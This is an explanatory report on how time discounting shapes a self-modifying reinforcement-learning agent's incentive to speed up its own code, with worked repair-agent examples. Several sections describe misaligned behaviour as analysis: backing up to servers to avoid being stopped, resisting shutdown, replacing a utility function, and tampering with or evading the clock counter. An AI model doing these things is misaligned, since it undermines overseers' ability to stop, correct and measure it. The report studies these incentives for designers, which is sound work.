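# Time-discounted reward for self-improving AI: when an agent has reason to speed up its own code, and when that reason is bounded

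## Discounted reward and agents that can change their own code

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that act to collect a numerical reward. A time discount gives reward less weight the later it arrives. Designers use discounts mainly to compare runs with no fixed end. In a system that can rewrite its own program, the discount also affects whether the system decides to improve its code, because the system loses working time while it makes the improvement and the discount sets how much the later benefit counts.

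Suppose an agent repairs faults in a company's software. It closes one ticket a minute and earns a reward of 1 for each, so its reward rate (the reward it collects per unit of time while working at its task) is 1 per minute. The run has an indefinite horizon, meaning it may stop at an unknown time or never. At any minute, the agent may stop closing tickets to work on its own code. It earns nothing until it returns to its task, but it may then be able to close two tickets a minute.

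The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, including the action of pausing to rewrite. To rank policies it needs one number for each, and the usual choice is the discounted value, the expected sum of all future rewards with each multiplied by its discount weight:

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.99 per minute, the reward for closing a ticket has weight 1 if the agent closes it now, 0.55 if it closes it in an hour, and about one two-millionth if it closes it in a day. In continuous time, reward after a delay t has weight e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. A γ of 0.99 per minute corresponds to a ρ of about 0.01005 per minute. The half-life, the delay that halves a reward's weight, is ln 2 / ρ, or 69 minutes.

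### Why an endless run needs a discount

Adding up the rewards without weights, the obvious alternative, fails on an endless run because the sum cannot rank a better agent above a worse one. An agent that earns 1 per step has an infinite total, and so does an agent that earns 2 per step. A repair agent that spent ten years on its code before closing a single ticket would also have an infinite total. Van Roy (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Objectives* that very many reward sequences reach plus infinity in this way.

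*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which the trouble goes beyond ties. An agent receives nothing until it first takes a certain action, which earns a single reward of (k−1)/k if taken in cycle k. Waiting always raises the reward a little, so an agent with a lifespan of m cycles does best to wait until cycle m. As m grows without limit, the best policy waits forever and collects zero, although a reward close to 1 was available. An agent that keeps improving its code forever and never opens the queue would be in the same position. A discount ends the waiting. By this report's own calculation, the best cycle in which to act is the 4th with γ = 0.9, the 10th or 11th (a tie) with γ = 0.99, and the 32nd with γ = 0.999.

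The discounted sum of rewards is finite whenever the reward per step is bounded. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* proves this in its chapter *Planning with Uncertainty*. Let S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Everything after the first term equals γS, so S = 1 + γS and S = 1/(1−γ). If no reward exceeds R_max, the discounted sum is at most R_max/(1−γ). The figures below take R_max = 1.

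| γ per step | Cap on discounted value | Half-life in steps | Share of weight in the first 1/(1−γ) steps | Steps that hold 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 65% | about 28 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 63% | about 298 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 63% | about 2,994 |

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks, or its effective horizon. Over a third of the weight lies beyond this point, as the table's fourth column shows, and covering 95% of the weight takes about three times that distance. Hutter instead uses "effective horizon" for the point that splits the weight in half, and calls 1/(1−γ) the quasi-horizon.

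The ceiling on reward per step matters a good deal for an agent that can speed itself up. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, note that rewards may grow by a factor μ per step and still give a finite total if γμ is below 1, but that the total is generally infinite otherwise. Suppose the repair agent could raise its reward rate by 1% every minute for ever, starting from 1. With γ = 0.99 the product is 0.9999 and the discounted value is 10,000. At 2% growth the product is 1.0098 and the sum diverges, discount or no discount. (Average reward, the long-run reward per unit of time, avoids discounting altogether.)

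### A preference, or a chance of being stopped

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish two meanings of γ. It can express a time value, where a unit of reward t steps away is worth γ^t now, as money due next year is worth less than money today. It can also account for the chance that something outside the agent's control ends the run, such as a person switching off a robot or an engine failure.

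A constant risk of being stopped leads to the same arithmetic as discounting. If the repair agent has a 1% chance of being stopped in each minute, it is still running after t minutes with probability 0.99^t. A ticket at that point therefore contributes 0.99^t to its expected total, even with no discount in the objective. The agent's mean lifespan is 1/(1−γ), here 100 minutes. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show that in continuous time, a known, constant hazard rate λ (the risk of stopping per unit of time) gives exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ).

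The two interpretations of γ differ once the agent can change its risk of being stopped. Suppose it can copy itself to backup servers and so cut that risk from 1% to 0.1% a minute. If γ is the chance of continuing for another minute, the agent has raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999, and the value of closing one ticket a minute has risen from 100 to 1,000. A rewrite that doubled its reward rate would have raised that value only to 200. As the risk goes to zero, the value grows without limit. If γ is instead a fixed preference in the objective, adding backup servers doesn't change it. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may misrepresent termination when its probability depends on the agent's states or actions.

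A designer can model time preference separately from the risk of being stopped. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves γ fixed and adds a function that gives the probability of continuing for each state and action. In the running example, a preference of γ = 0.99 and a 1% stopping risk give a combined factor of 0.9801, which makes steady work worth about 50. Removing the risk entirely raises that value to 100, so self-protection can at most double the agent's value here, whereas the gain had no limit when discounting came only from stopping risk.

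Even with a fixed preference, the agent is not indifferent to being switched off, because it collects no reward once it has stopped. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes Thornley's argument about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, lower the chance that someone presses it, or raise that chance. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it has the opposite preference.

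Which preference it has can depend on the zero point of the reward scale. *Planning with Uncertainty* models stopping as a state that returns zero reward forever. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats death the same way and proves that AIμ, an idealised agent that knows its true environment, seeks death if its rewards range from −1 to 0. If nothing can stop a run, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the agent can influence when the run stops, c is added only to the steps before stopping, so a positive c favours continuing and a negative c favours stopping. For example, a repair agent that receives 1 per closed ticket has a reason to keep running, while one that loses 1 for every minute a ticket is open has a reason to stop, unless it can clear the queue.

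### What self-modification covers

An agent self-modifies when it changes the program that will choose its later actions. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model each action as having two parts, what the agent does in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. An agent that always selects its current policy is non-modifying. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because a program that updates its estimates from experience still follows one fixed rule from histories to actions, even as its behaviour changes.

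A rewrite of the repair agent's code might produce the same decisions faster, improve the decisions (for example, by teaching the agent to group related faults), or change the agent's objective. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the last case with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function (the function that scores outcomes) with the constant 1. The agent then has a perfect score and no reason to play chess. They prove that the option to self-modify does no harm if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. The proof assumes perfect optimisation, and Tětek and colleagues show that the result fails for agents that sometimes pick slightly worse actions. Tětek and colleagues also count indirect routes, such as influencing the human operator, as self-modification.

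Hibbard (2012) shows in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent with a constant discount γ will change neither its utility function nor γ, provided that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program and that the agent switches only for a strict gain. This supports treating γ as a fixed preference. Hibbard adds that the agent may still modify its physical implementation to get more computing resources.

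In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each step yields one action however long the agent takes to compute it, so faster code has no benefit. They do mention rewrites that make code faster, with the Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving a gain, as their example. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) starts from the fact that a real agent has limited time to compute. The equations that define the best action look ahead through every possible future, and computing them exactly can take impossibly large resources, so a real agent approximates them. A better approximation picks better actions. Hibbard concludes that such an agent should be able to predict that more resources would raise its sum of future discounted utility.

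The agent cannot make that prediction by running its faster self's computation, because it lacks the resources, and the world would keep changing while it tried to do so slowly. Hibbard proposes that the agent instead learn a model of itself from its own history. It records the discounted value that followed its past actions, adds these values to its observations, and fits a single model to the combined data. He illustrates this with chess, where Ferreira found an approximate relation between a program's search depth and its playing strength, which can be used to estimate how strong a deeper-searching program will be before anyone builds it. The repair agent could make a similar estimate from a log of tickets closed under light and heavy server load. Hibbard offers a formal framework without experiments, and a relation fitted to small changes in resources may not hold for large ones. Still,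 the agent needs only an ordinary objective and a record of its own performance, not a drive toward power.

### What "bounded" can mean

An agent has a reason to improve itself if it predicts that doing so will bring more reward. People who hope that discounting will limit this incentive often say that discounting makes it bounded. "Bounded" can describe the total value of improving, the time spent improving, or the capability at which improving stops. A bound on one of these need not give a useful bound on another.

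Suppose the repair agent has γ = 0.99 and can earn at most 10 reward units a minute. Its discounted value can then never exceed 1,000. Continuing to earn 1 unit a minute is worth 100, so self-improvement can add at most 900. If the agent can rewrite its code in the background without losing working time, and each rewrite closes half the remaining gap to the maximum, it always has a reason to make another. The time it spends improving is then unbounded, even though the value of improving is bounded. If rewriting does take working time, the agent might rationally stop after a week. Knowing that it stopped after a week doesn't tell us how capable it had become by then, which is what someone worried about what the system could do would care about.

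These bounds depend on the designer's choice of reward cap and discount rate. Without a cap, the 2% growth case above applies, and even the total value can be infinite. The discount rate determines how much a late payoff matters. Everitt and colleagues show that, with utility between 0 and 1 per step, events from step t onward can change the total by at most γ^(t−1)/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, events after the first 1,000 steps can therefore change the total by at most 0.0043, less than a hundredth of one ticket. With γ = 0.999, the limit is 368.

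The discount need not be exponential. Fedus and colleagues, following Sozou, show that if the agent does not know its hazard rate and holds an exponential prior over it with mean k, the weight becomes 1/(1 + kt), a hyperbolic discount. With a mean hazard of 1% a minute, a ticket a day away has a weight of about 6.5%, compared with one two-millionth under the exponential discount. The weights shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so the agents that earn 1 and 2 a minute tie again. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) covers a broader family of discounts by using a gamma distribution over the hazard rate. Completing its integral gives the weight (β/(β+t))^α, where α and β are the distribution's shape and rate. The total for steady work is finite only when α is greater than 1.

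The cap of 1/(1−γ) is defined in steps, and the formula doesn't specify how long a step lasts. A γ of 0.99 gives a half-life of about 69 steps, which is 69 minutes if a step is a minute and 69 milliseconds if it is a millisecond. If each step is one decision by the agent, any rewrite that makes the agent decide faster also shortens the half-life in minutes.

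## Choosing the clock: seconds, decisions or computation steps

A discount factor can apply per second of outside time, per decision by the agent, or per operation of its processor. If the agent's speed never changes, the choice hardly matters, because a fixed conversion rate relates each clock to the others. A rewrite that makes the agent faster changes that rate, so the agent's reason to make the rewrite depends on which clock the discount uses.

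### Three clocks in a world that waits

Suppose the repair agent has an endless queue of small faults, and nothing in the queue changes while it works. Each job takes n operations, the hardware runs s operations per second, and each finished job earns a reward of 1. The agent starts each job as soon as it finishes the previous one. It therefore completes job j after jn/s seconds, j decisions (counting one per job) and jn operations. The values below are calculated from these assumptions, not taken from a published source.

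If the discount runs by seconds at rate ρ, each reward has e^(−ρn/s) times the weight of the one before it. The first reward has this weight too, since the first job also takes time. Adding up the series for each clock gives:

- by seconds: V = 1/(e^(ρn/s) − 1)
- by decisions: V = γ/(1−γ)
- by operations: V = γ^n/(1−γ^n)

The value by seconds depends on both n and s, so any speed-up raises it. With ρ = 0.01 per second, cutting a job from 10 seconds to 5 raises the value from 9.5 to 19.5. When ρn/s is small, the value is close to s/(ρn) − ½, so it grows almost in proportion to speed, without limit. The value by decisions contains neither n nor s. With γ = 0.9 per decision, it is 9 both before and after the speed-up. The value by operations contains n but not s, so the agent gains from leaner code but not from a faster processor.

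The table starts from a job of 10 billion operations on hardware that runs 1 billion per second. The discount per operation is one part in 10¹¹, chosen so that the first and third clocks agree at the start.

| Change | By seconds | By decisions | By operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Hardware twice as fast | 19.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Code that needs half the operations | 19.5 | 9 | 19.5 |
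| Code that needs twice the operations, on hardware four times as fast | 19.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Code that needs ten times the operations and earns twice the reward per job | 1.2 | 18 | 1.2 |

An agent that discounts by operations would reject the heavier code on faster hardware, even though the combination closes tickets twice as fast. Discounting per generated token in a language model would have much the same effect, since the model does roughly equal work for each token.

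A designer who discounts by decisions to remove the agent's incentive to speed up also removes any reason for it to finish soon. In the last row, the agent accepts a tenfold slowdown because the discount doesn't depend on how long a job takes. It would also accept a rewrite that added 1% to the reward per job but made each job a thousand times slower, since that raises the value from 9 to 9.09. Each 10-second repair would then take almost three hours.

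The decision clock also doesn't remove every reason for self-improvement. If a job takes ten decisions, the value with γ = 0.9 is 0.54. An agent that learned to issue the whole repair as a single command would raise the value to 9 without running any faster.

### When the world does not wait

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. The agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state, all in one step. In a semi-Markov decision process, an action can take a variable amount of time. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes the small change this requires. If an action takes N steps, the value of whatever follows has weight γ^N instead of γ.

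Bradtke and Duff, in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Continuous-Time Markov Decision Problems*, treat time as continuous. Reward arrives at rate r while an action is under way. An action lasting time T yields a discounted reward of r(1−e^(−βT))/β, where β is the discount rate, and the value of the next state is multiplied by e^(−βT). If every transition takes exactly one unit of time, the model reduces to the ordinary discrete-time one.

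Suppose that a fault costs the company 1 per second until the agent repairs it. With β = 0.01, the formula gives a cost of 9.5 for a 10-second repair and 4.9 for a 5-second repair. Without any discount, the costs would be 10 and 5. Nearly all the benefit of a faster repair comes from the shorter outage rather than the discount.

If the environment changes while the agent works, speed can increase its reward even when the discount doesn't depend on elapsed time. Suppose tickets expire at random, at a rate of 5% per second, because customers give up. The agent works each job to the end but gets no reward for an expired ticket. The average reward is then 0.61 for a 10-second job and 0.78 for a 5-second job. Discounting by decisions with γ = 0.9, cutting the job time from 10 seconds to 5 raises the value from 5.5 to 7.0, whereas it made no difference when tickets didn't expire. Further speed-ups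 still help, but they can't raise the value above 9, because a job never yields more than 1. Discounting by seconds, the same change raises the value from 5.8 to 15.2, and further speed-ups can raise it without limit.

Some researchers build the agent's thinking time into the model. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) give the agent exactly one timestep to choose an action while the previous action is still taking effect. They prove that this is the same as an ordinary decision process whose state also includes the action in progress, which is equivalent to a constant delay of one step. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm for continuous control, performed worse when simulated control tasks kept moving while the agent chose. Their own algorithm, designed for the delay, did better in real time, and in four of six tasks it even beat Soft Actor-Critic running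 without the real-time constraint. Some of the loss therefore came from Soft Actor-Critic having to learn about the delay from data, and a designer can recover that part without faster hardware.

A slow agent also leaves the world unattended between its actions. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, measure regret, the shortfall in reward against the best policy acting at every step of the environment. They split it into three parts, which come from learning, from inaction and from delay. Inaction covers the steps on which the environment applies some default behaviour because the agent has not yet answered. If the agent computes one action at a time, the worst-case regret per second from inaction grows in proportion to

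(τ_θ − τ_M)/(τ_M τ_θ) = 1/τ_M − 1/τ_θ

where τ_M is the length of an environment step and τ_θ is the time the agent needs for one action. The right-hand side is the number of steps per second on which the agent does nothing. In a game running at 60 frames per second, an agent that takes a sixth of a second per action misses 54 frames every second. More training doesn't reduce this number, so in the worst case the regret per second never fades.

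Their remedy is to run several copies of the agent's network with staggered start times. In the example above, ten copies could supply an action for every frame. Each action is still based on an observation ten frames old, and the harm depends on how predictable the world is. If the most likely next state has a probability of 0.95 at the least predictable point, the corresponding factor in the lower bound on regret is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.4, compared with zero in a deterministic world.

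Riemer and colleagues tested this on Game Boy and Atari games that ran at their normal speed. In Tetris, agents that computed one action at a time did no better than random play once the network had a million parameters or more, whereas staggered agents kept a much higher reward rate at around a billion parameters. Delay hurt performance more in Boxing, where the opponent is erratic, than in the more predictable Krull. The number of copies needed rose roughly in line with the time per action. Ten copies also perform ten times as many operations per second, which would raise the discount rate per second tenfold for an agent that discounted by operations but would not change it for one that discounted by seconds.

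An agent can also choose how long to think. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent with a fast reflex policy, a slower planner, and a small network that decides how many frames the planner may use. The reflex policy acts while the planner runs. If planning takes k frames, the agent collects the rewards from those frames and then the value of the resulting state, weighted by γ^k. At γ = 0.99 per frame, four frames of planning reduce that weight by only about 4%, so what happens in the game during those frames usually matters more. The learned choice beat fixed planning times in real-time Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, and in two board games with a running clock. In the first three games, every setting had the same computation per frame, so the gain came from using it at better moments.

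A current language model can answer so slowly that it falls behind a model it would otherwise beat. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, built 180 tasks from six types of game and scored progress from 0 to 100. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that takes about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a decision model that takes about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six types when the game paused for each answer, but when the game kept running, it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. In one Snake run, a model chose a left turn that was safe when it received the board. The answer took 824 milliseconds, and by then the snake had moved down a square, so the turn killed it.

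Speed alone did not produce good play either. The fastest model that Pan and colleagues tested answered in a quarter of a second and scored 7.42, while the best took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62. They raised Jev's average to 24.19 without changing its weights by having the slow model analyze Jev's failures and write instructions for it between games.

Speed also matters in other benchmarks. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) uses simulated high-frequency trading and a fighting game, where larger models give better answers but too slowly. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) reports that models which led with unlimited time lost their advantage in real time, and that GLM-4.6 did well in real time when it ran on highly optimised infrastructure. In such settings an agent can gain from faster hardware even if its decisions don't improve. However, these are games and simulations with tight deadlines, and speed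 would matter far less in a repair queue where tickets stay open for days.

### Rescaling γ when the step length changes

A designer who wants to discount by seconds usually still has to write the objective in steps. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) distinguishes physical time from algorithmic time, the number of steps or actions. If γ is the discount factor for one unit of physical time and a step lasts δt units, the factor per step should be γ^δt. Reward that accrues continuously at rate r should count as r·δt per step.

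Suppose γ is 0.99 for one-second steps, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 seconds. If a rewrite lets the agent act every tenth of a second, γ should rise to 0.99^0.1, or about 0.9990, to keep the horizon at 100 seconds, which is now about 1,000 steps. If the designer leaves γ at 0.99, the horizon is still about 100 steps, but those steps now last only 10 seconds in total. Tallec and colleagues note that such an agent becomes increasingly short-sighted as its steps get shorter.

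Reward that accrues over time should also be scaled to the step length. An agent that receives 1 per second should receive 0.1 per tenth of a second. Giving it 1 for each of the shorter steps would multiply its value by ten for no extra work. But the one-time reward for closing a ticket should stay at 1 whatever the step length, because the number of tickets closed does not depend on how finely the designer divides time.

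Forgetting to rescale the discount factor also changes the agent's incentive to improve itself further. Before the rewrite, a benefit that begins after a minute has weight 0.99⁶⁰, or 0.55. After the rewrite, the same minute contains 600 steps and the weight is 0.0024. An agent using the unscaled factor would pass up almost any improvement that took a minute of work. It would be just as likely to pass up a careful repair that took a minute, which limits the effect's usefulness as a brake on self-improvement.

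Short steps can cause problems even when γ is scaled correctly. Tallec and colleagues prove that the difference in value between two actions shrinks in proportion to δt. Small estimation errors can then be larger than the differences, which is a problem for Q-learning, a family of methods that estimate the value of each action and pick the highest. In their experiments, standard versions of Q-learning broke down with small steps despite a properly scaled γ, and the researchers had to estimate the differences separately to get stable results.

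### Should a faster mind discount by subjective time?

An unscaled γ per computation step discounts reward by subjective time, meaning time measured by how much thinking the agent gets done. There is an informal dispute about whether fast machine minds would naturally discount this way. One view is that a machine that could think as much in a day as a person does in a century would care about tomorrow as little as people care about the next century. On that view, a discounting half-life of 20 years for a person would become slightly under five hours for the machine.

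The opposing view ties the discount to how long the agent expects to last and how far ahead it can predict. Thinking faster doesn't necessarily change either. If an operator has a 1% chance of switching the repair agent off each minute, that chance stays the same when the agent thinks ten times as fast, and the agent closes more tickets before it stops. Its forecasts of customer demand also go out of date only as fast as demand changes. This view seems right for most risks, but not all. If the agent crashes on average once per trillion operations, doubling its speed doubles the risk per second, and the discount for this risk should be applied per operation.

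If the discount is simply a preference, neither argument settles which unit to use, because the designer decides what the formula counts. Hibbard's result that an agent with a constant γ has no reason to change it holds for whichever unit the designer chose. One advantage of subjective discounting for a cautious designer is that it removes the reward for faster hardware in a waiting world. But it also makes a fast agent extremely impatient in ordinary time. If the repair agent became a thousand times faster, the result of an overnight test would have practically no weight in its decisions.

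### Scores that favour fast, poor agents

Discounting by seconds rewards both speed and quality, and an agent may give up some quality to gain speed. Hernández-Orallo's *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* illustrates this with students who answer as many exercises as they can in half an hour. One gets 4 right out of 5 and another gets 18 out of 42. A third guesses at random through 5,000 exercises and gets 50 right, the highest total score.

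He also considers multiplying the average score by the square root of the number of exercises, which gives speed less weight, but a sufficiently fast guesser still wins. By simple arithmetic, someone who is right once in a thousand tries overtakes the student with 18 out of 42 after about 7.7 million exercises. Hernández-Orallo concludes that any score which increases with speed has this flaw. Strictly, this is true only if the score increases without limit, since a cap on the credit for speed would also limit the guesser's score.

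The repair agent faces the same trade-off when it discounts by seconds. If failed repairs carry no penalty, a rewrite that halves its success rate but makes each attempt three times as fast raises the agent's value by more than half. Averaging the score per attempt removes the credit for speed, but it lets an agent guess quickly until its average happens to be good and then stop.

Hernández-Orallo proposes that rewards run from −1 to 1, balanced so that random action earns zero on average at any speed. He also proposes averaging the score over only part of the agent's record, with that part shrinking the longer the agent stays idle. If an agent stops 10 minutes into a 30-minute test, the score covers only the first third of its actions. He proves that random agents can no longer secure a positive score in the long run by stopping, although an agent can still gain something by choosing when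 to act. The equivalent for the repair agent would be penalties for failed repairs, which work only if the designer can detect the failures.

### Tampering with the clock

A time discount depends on a counter, and an agent that can rewrite its own program may be able to rewrite the counter too. In the formula for seconds, halving the counter's rate raises the value from 9.5 to 19.5, just as doubling the processor's speed does, and is likely to be much easier. If the agent stopped the counter, all later jobs would have equal weight and the total would be infinite.

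Whether the agent gains by tampering depends on how the designer wrote the objective. If the weight depends on actual elapsed time, and the counter is only the agent's estimate of it, then a slow counter only makes the agent misjudge its options. An agent that foresaw this and judged the change by its current utility function would leave the counter alone, by the result of Everitt and colleagues. If the objective instead takes the weight from whatever number the counter shows, slowing the counter is a real improvement by the agent's own standard.

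In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a design in which the hardware adds one to a variable called *time* in every cycle. The machine can rewrite the rest of its state, including the part that searches for proofs, but not *time* or the other variables that the hardware reserves. It relies on *time* because its proofs refer to particular moments and its objective adds up expected reward from the current time onward, without a discount. Schmidhuber assumes that the hardware protects *time* and does not test this against an agent that tries to get round it.

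A counter of this kind also counts processor cycles, so a discount based on it would count operations, with the effects worked out above. The agent could also slow this clock without tampering with it, by sending work to another computer whose cycles do not count. To discount by seconds, the designer needs a time source outside the agent's machine, such as signed timestamps from a server that the operator runs. This protects the clock only as long as the agent cannot control the server or hold back its messages.

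## Working out whether one speed-up is worth its cost

Once the designer has chosen a clock, the agent can compare the reward it would lose while rewriting its code with the extra reward it would earn afterwards. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does this by searching for a proof that rewriting now has a higher expected reward than waiting for a better rewrite.

### How a Gödel machine decides

The machine starts with two programs. One works at the task and need not be good at it. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the starting software and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The objective is

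u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(L)]

which is the expected sum of all rewards from the present step t to the end of the machine's lifetime L. (Schmidhuber writes T for the lifetime, but the formulas below need T for the length of a rewrite.) The machine may or may not know L in advance, and an action that lengthens its life can raise u.

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. It looks for a "target theorem", which states that running the candidate at time t₁ has higher utility than leaving the code alone. t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the result and switching both take time. If the check finishes before t₁, the machine runs the candidate.

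An agent that leaves its code alone keeps searching, so the utility of leaving it alone already includes any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from this. If the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. Suppose the repair agent has found a rewrite that would make it 10% faster, and an hour later would find one that would double its speed. If installing the first would delay the second so long that total reward fell, the target theorem cannot be proved, and the machine keeps searching.

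The result is optimal only relative to the axioms and the initial proof searcher. The machine makes only the changes it can prove useful with the time and memory it has, and Schmidhuber notes that in some contrived environments it can never prove a target theorem. The theorem covers only the choice at t₁, not whether the search up to that point was worth the time. The designer made that decision by installing the searcher, though the machine can revise it later by changing how it divides its time between searching and working. It may even delete the searcher if the best policy is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible.

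A proof only has to establish which utility is higher, not the exact values. In Schmidhuber's example, a rewrite that doubles the speed of one subroutine of the proof searcher may be easy to prove worthwhile, because the time the rewrite takes is negligible compared with the machine's lifetime. In another example, a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years spends 10 of them building faster hardware. At a steady reward rate, this is worthwhile if the new hardware raises the rate by more than 11%, because 90 years at the new rate then yield more reward than 100 at the old one.

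The theorem holds for any objective that the designer can formalise, so a discounted sum could replace the plain one. The time spent on a speed-up should then be compared with the discount's half-life rather than the agent's lifetime, L. An agent with an indefinite horizon may have no known L, and an amount of time that is tiny compared with a century can be large compared with a half-life of an hour.

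### The rule for a steady stream of reward

Suppose the agent earns reward at a steady rate r, would go on doing so forever, and discounts by elapsed time at rate ρ. Continuing as it is has a value of r/ρ. If it stops work for a time T and then earns k times as much, the value is k·r·e^(−ρT)/ρ. The rewrite therefore pays if

k·e^(−ρT) > 1, which means T < ln k / ρ

This rule and its variants below come from arithmetic, not a published source. The present rate r cancels out, so slow and fast agents accept the same delay for the same speed-up. Since the half-life is ln 2 / ρ, the longest acceptable stop is log₂ k half-lives. A doubling in speed justifies a stop of at most one half-life, and a 10% gain justifies at most 0.14 of one.

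With γ = 0.99 per minute, a doubling of speed that takes 10 minutes raises the value of the repair agent's work from 100 to 181. A doubling that takes 69 minutes leaves the value at 100, and one that takes two hours lowers it to 60.

| Reward rate multiplied by | Longest stop in half-lives | Half-life of 69 minutes | Half-life of a day | Half-life of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.014 | 1 minute | 21 minutes | 5 days |
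| 1.1 | 0.14 | 9.5 minutes | 3.3 hours | 50 days |
| 2 | 1 | 69 minutes | 1 day | 1 year |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.8 hours | 3.3 days | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11.5 hours | 10 days | 10 years |

For small gains the limit is close to the gain divided by ρ, so 1/ρ takes the place of the lifetime. The limit grows slowly for large gains. If the agent can never earn more than ten times its present rate, no rewrite justifies stopping for more than 3.3 half-lives, however fast the code becomes.

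The factor k applies to the agent's overall reward rate, not just to the code it changes. If a subroutine accounts for a tenth of the time on each ticket, doubling its speed raises the reward rate by only 5.3%, which justifies a pause of about 5 minutes instead of 69. A constant risk of being shut down from outside also shortens the acceptable pause, because it adds to ρ. An added risk of 1% per minute would reduce the longest pause worth taking for doubling the reward rate from 69 minutes to 34.

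### Working through the rewrite

An agent may be able to keep earning while it rewrites its code. If it earns a fraction a of its usual rate during the rewrite, the limit becomes

T < ln(1 + (k−1)/(1−a)) / ρ

The fraction inside the logarithm is the later gain divided by the present loss. If the agent gives up 10% of its output to gain 10% later, the fraction is 1 and the rewrite can take up to one half-life. If the agent stops work entirely for the same gain, the limit is 0.14 of a half-life. As a approaches 1, the limit grows without bound, because the agent loses almost no output during the rewrite.

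Working part-time on the rewrite doesn't help if the rewrite then takes proportionally longer. For the doubling that needs 10 minutes of the repair agent's full attention, stopping work completely gives a value of 181. Spending half its time on the rewrite for 20 minutes gives 173, and spending a tenth of its time for 100 minutes gives 130. In this model, the best choice is always either to stop work completely or not to make the rewrite. Continuing the task during the rewrite helps only when the rewrite uses resources that the task doesn't need, such as spare servers.

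For the same average delay, the agent is more willing to start a rewrite when the delay is uncertain. The repair agent refuses to double its speed if the rewrite is certain to take two hours. If the rewrite is equally likely to finish at once or take four hours, the average is still two hours, but the value is 109 and the agent accepts, because doubling a delay less than doubles the value lost to discounting.

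The agent also has no reason to count time it has already spent, so partway through a rewrite it compares only the time still needed with the limit. If it wrongly estimates at every check that the doubling needs just one more hour, it will never go back to closing tickets.

### A chance that the rewrite ruins the agent

If a rewrite has a probability p of ruining the agent, so that it earns nothing from then on, the condition becomes

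(1−p)·k·e^(−ρT) > 1

Even a rewrite that takes no time is then worthwhile only if p is below 1 − 1/k. This limit is 9% for a 10% speed-up, 50% for a doubling of speed, and 90% for a tenfold speed-up. It doesn't depend on the discount rate ρ, so a designer cannot make the agent more careful about sudden ruin by changing ρ.

The agent would accept a 49% chance of ruining a working system in order to double its output, a risk few operators would take. It would do so because its objective counts ruin as zero reward and leaves out the damage that a broken system might do. If the designer added a penalty for ruin equal to ten times the value of the agent's present work, the agent would accept a risk of at most 8% for an instant doubling.

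Backups make risky rewrites more attractive. Suppose a rewrite that would double the agent's speed takes 30 minutes and has an even chance of failing. If failure is final, attempting the rewrite is worth 74, compared with 100 for leaving the code alone. If the agent can restore its old code in 10 minutes, the attempt is worth 107, so the agent goes ahead. A designer who provides backups for safety should therefore expect more attempted rewrites.

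### One job with one payoff

The rule changes if the agent has a single large job and receives its only reward at the end. Suppose the job is to rebuild a billing system, which would take ten hours at the agent's present speed. For any positive discount rate, an earlier payoff is worth more than a later one, so the agent should choose whichever plan finishes first. A job of length D takes T + D/k with the rewrite, which is shorter than D if

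T < D(1 − 1/k)

For the ten-hour job, doubling the code's speed is worthwhile if the change takes less than five hours to implement, and a 10% speed-up is worthwhile if it takes less than 55 minutes. No speed-up is worthwhile if it takes ten hours or more. These limits are the same whether the half-life is an hour or a century. With no discount, the agent would be indifferent about when it finished.

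The discount rate still affects whether the agent takes the job. With a half-life of 69 minutes, a reward ten hours away is multiplied by 0.0024, so the agent would prefer almost any small task with an immediate reward.

In practice an agent may have a queue of large jobs. If each takes time D and pays on completion, the limit is

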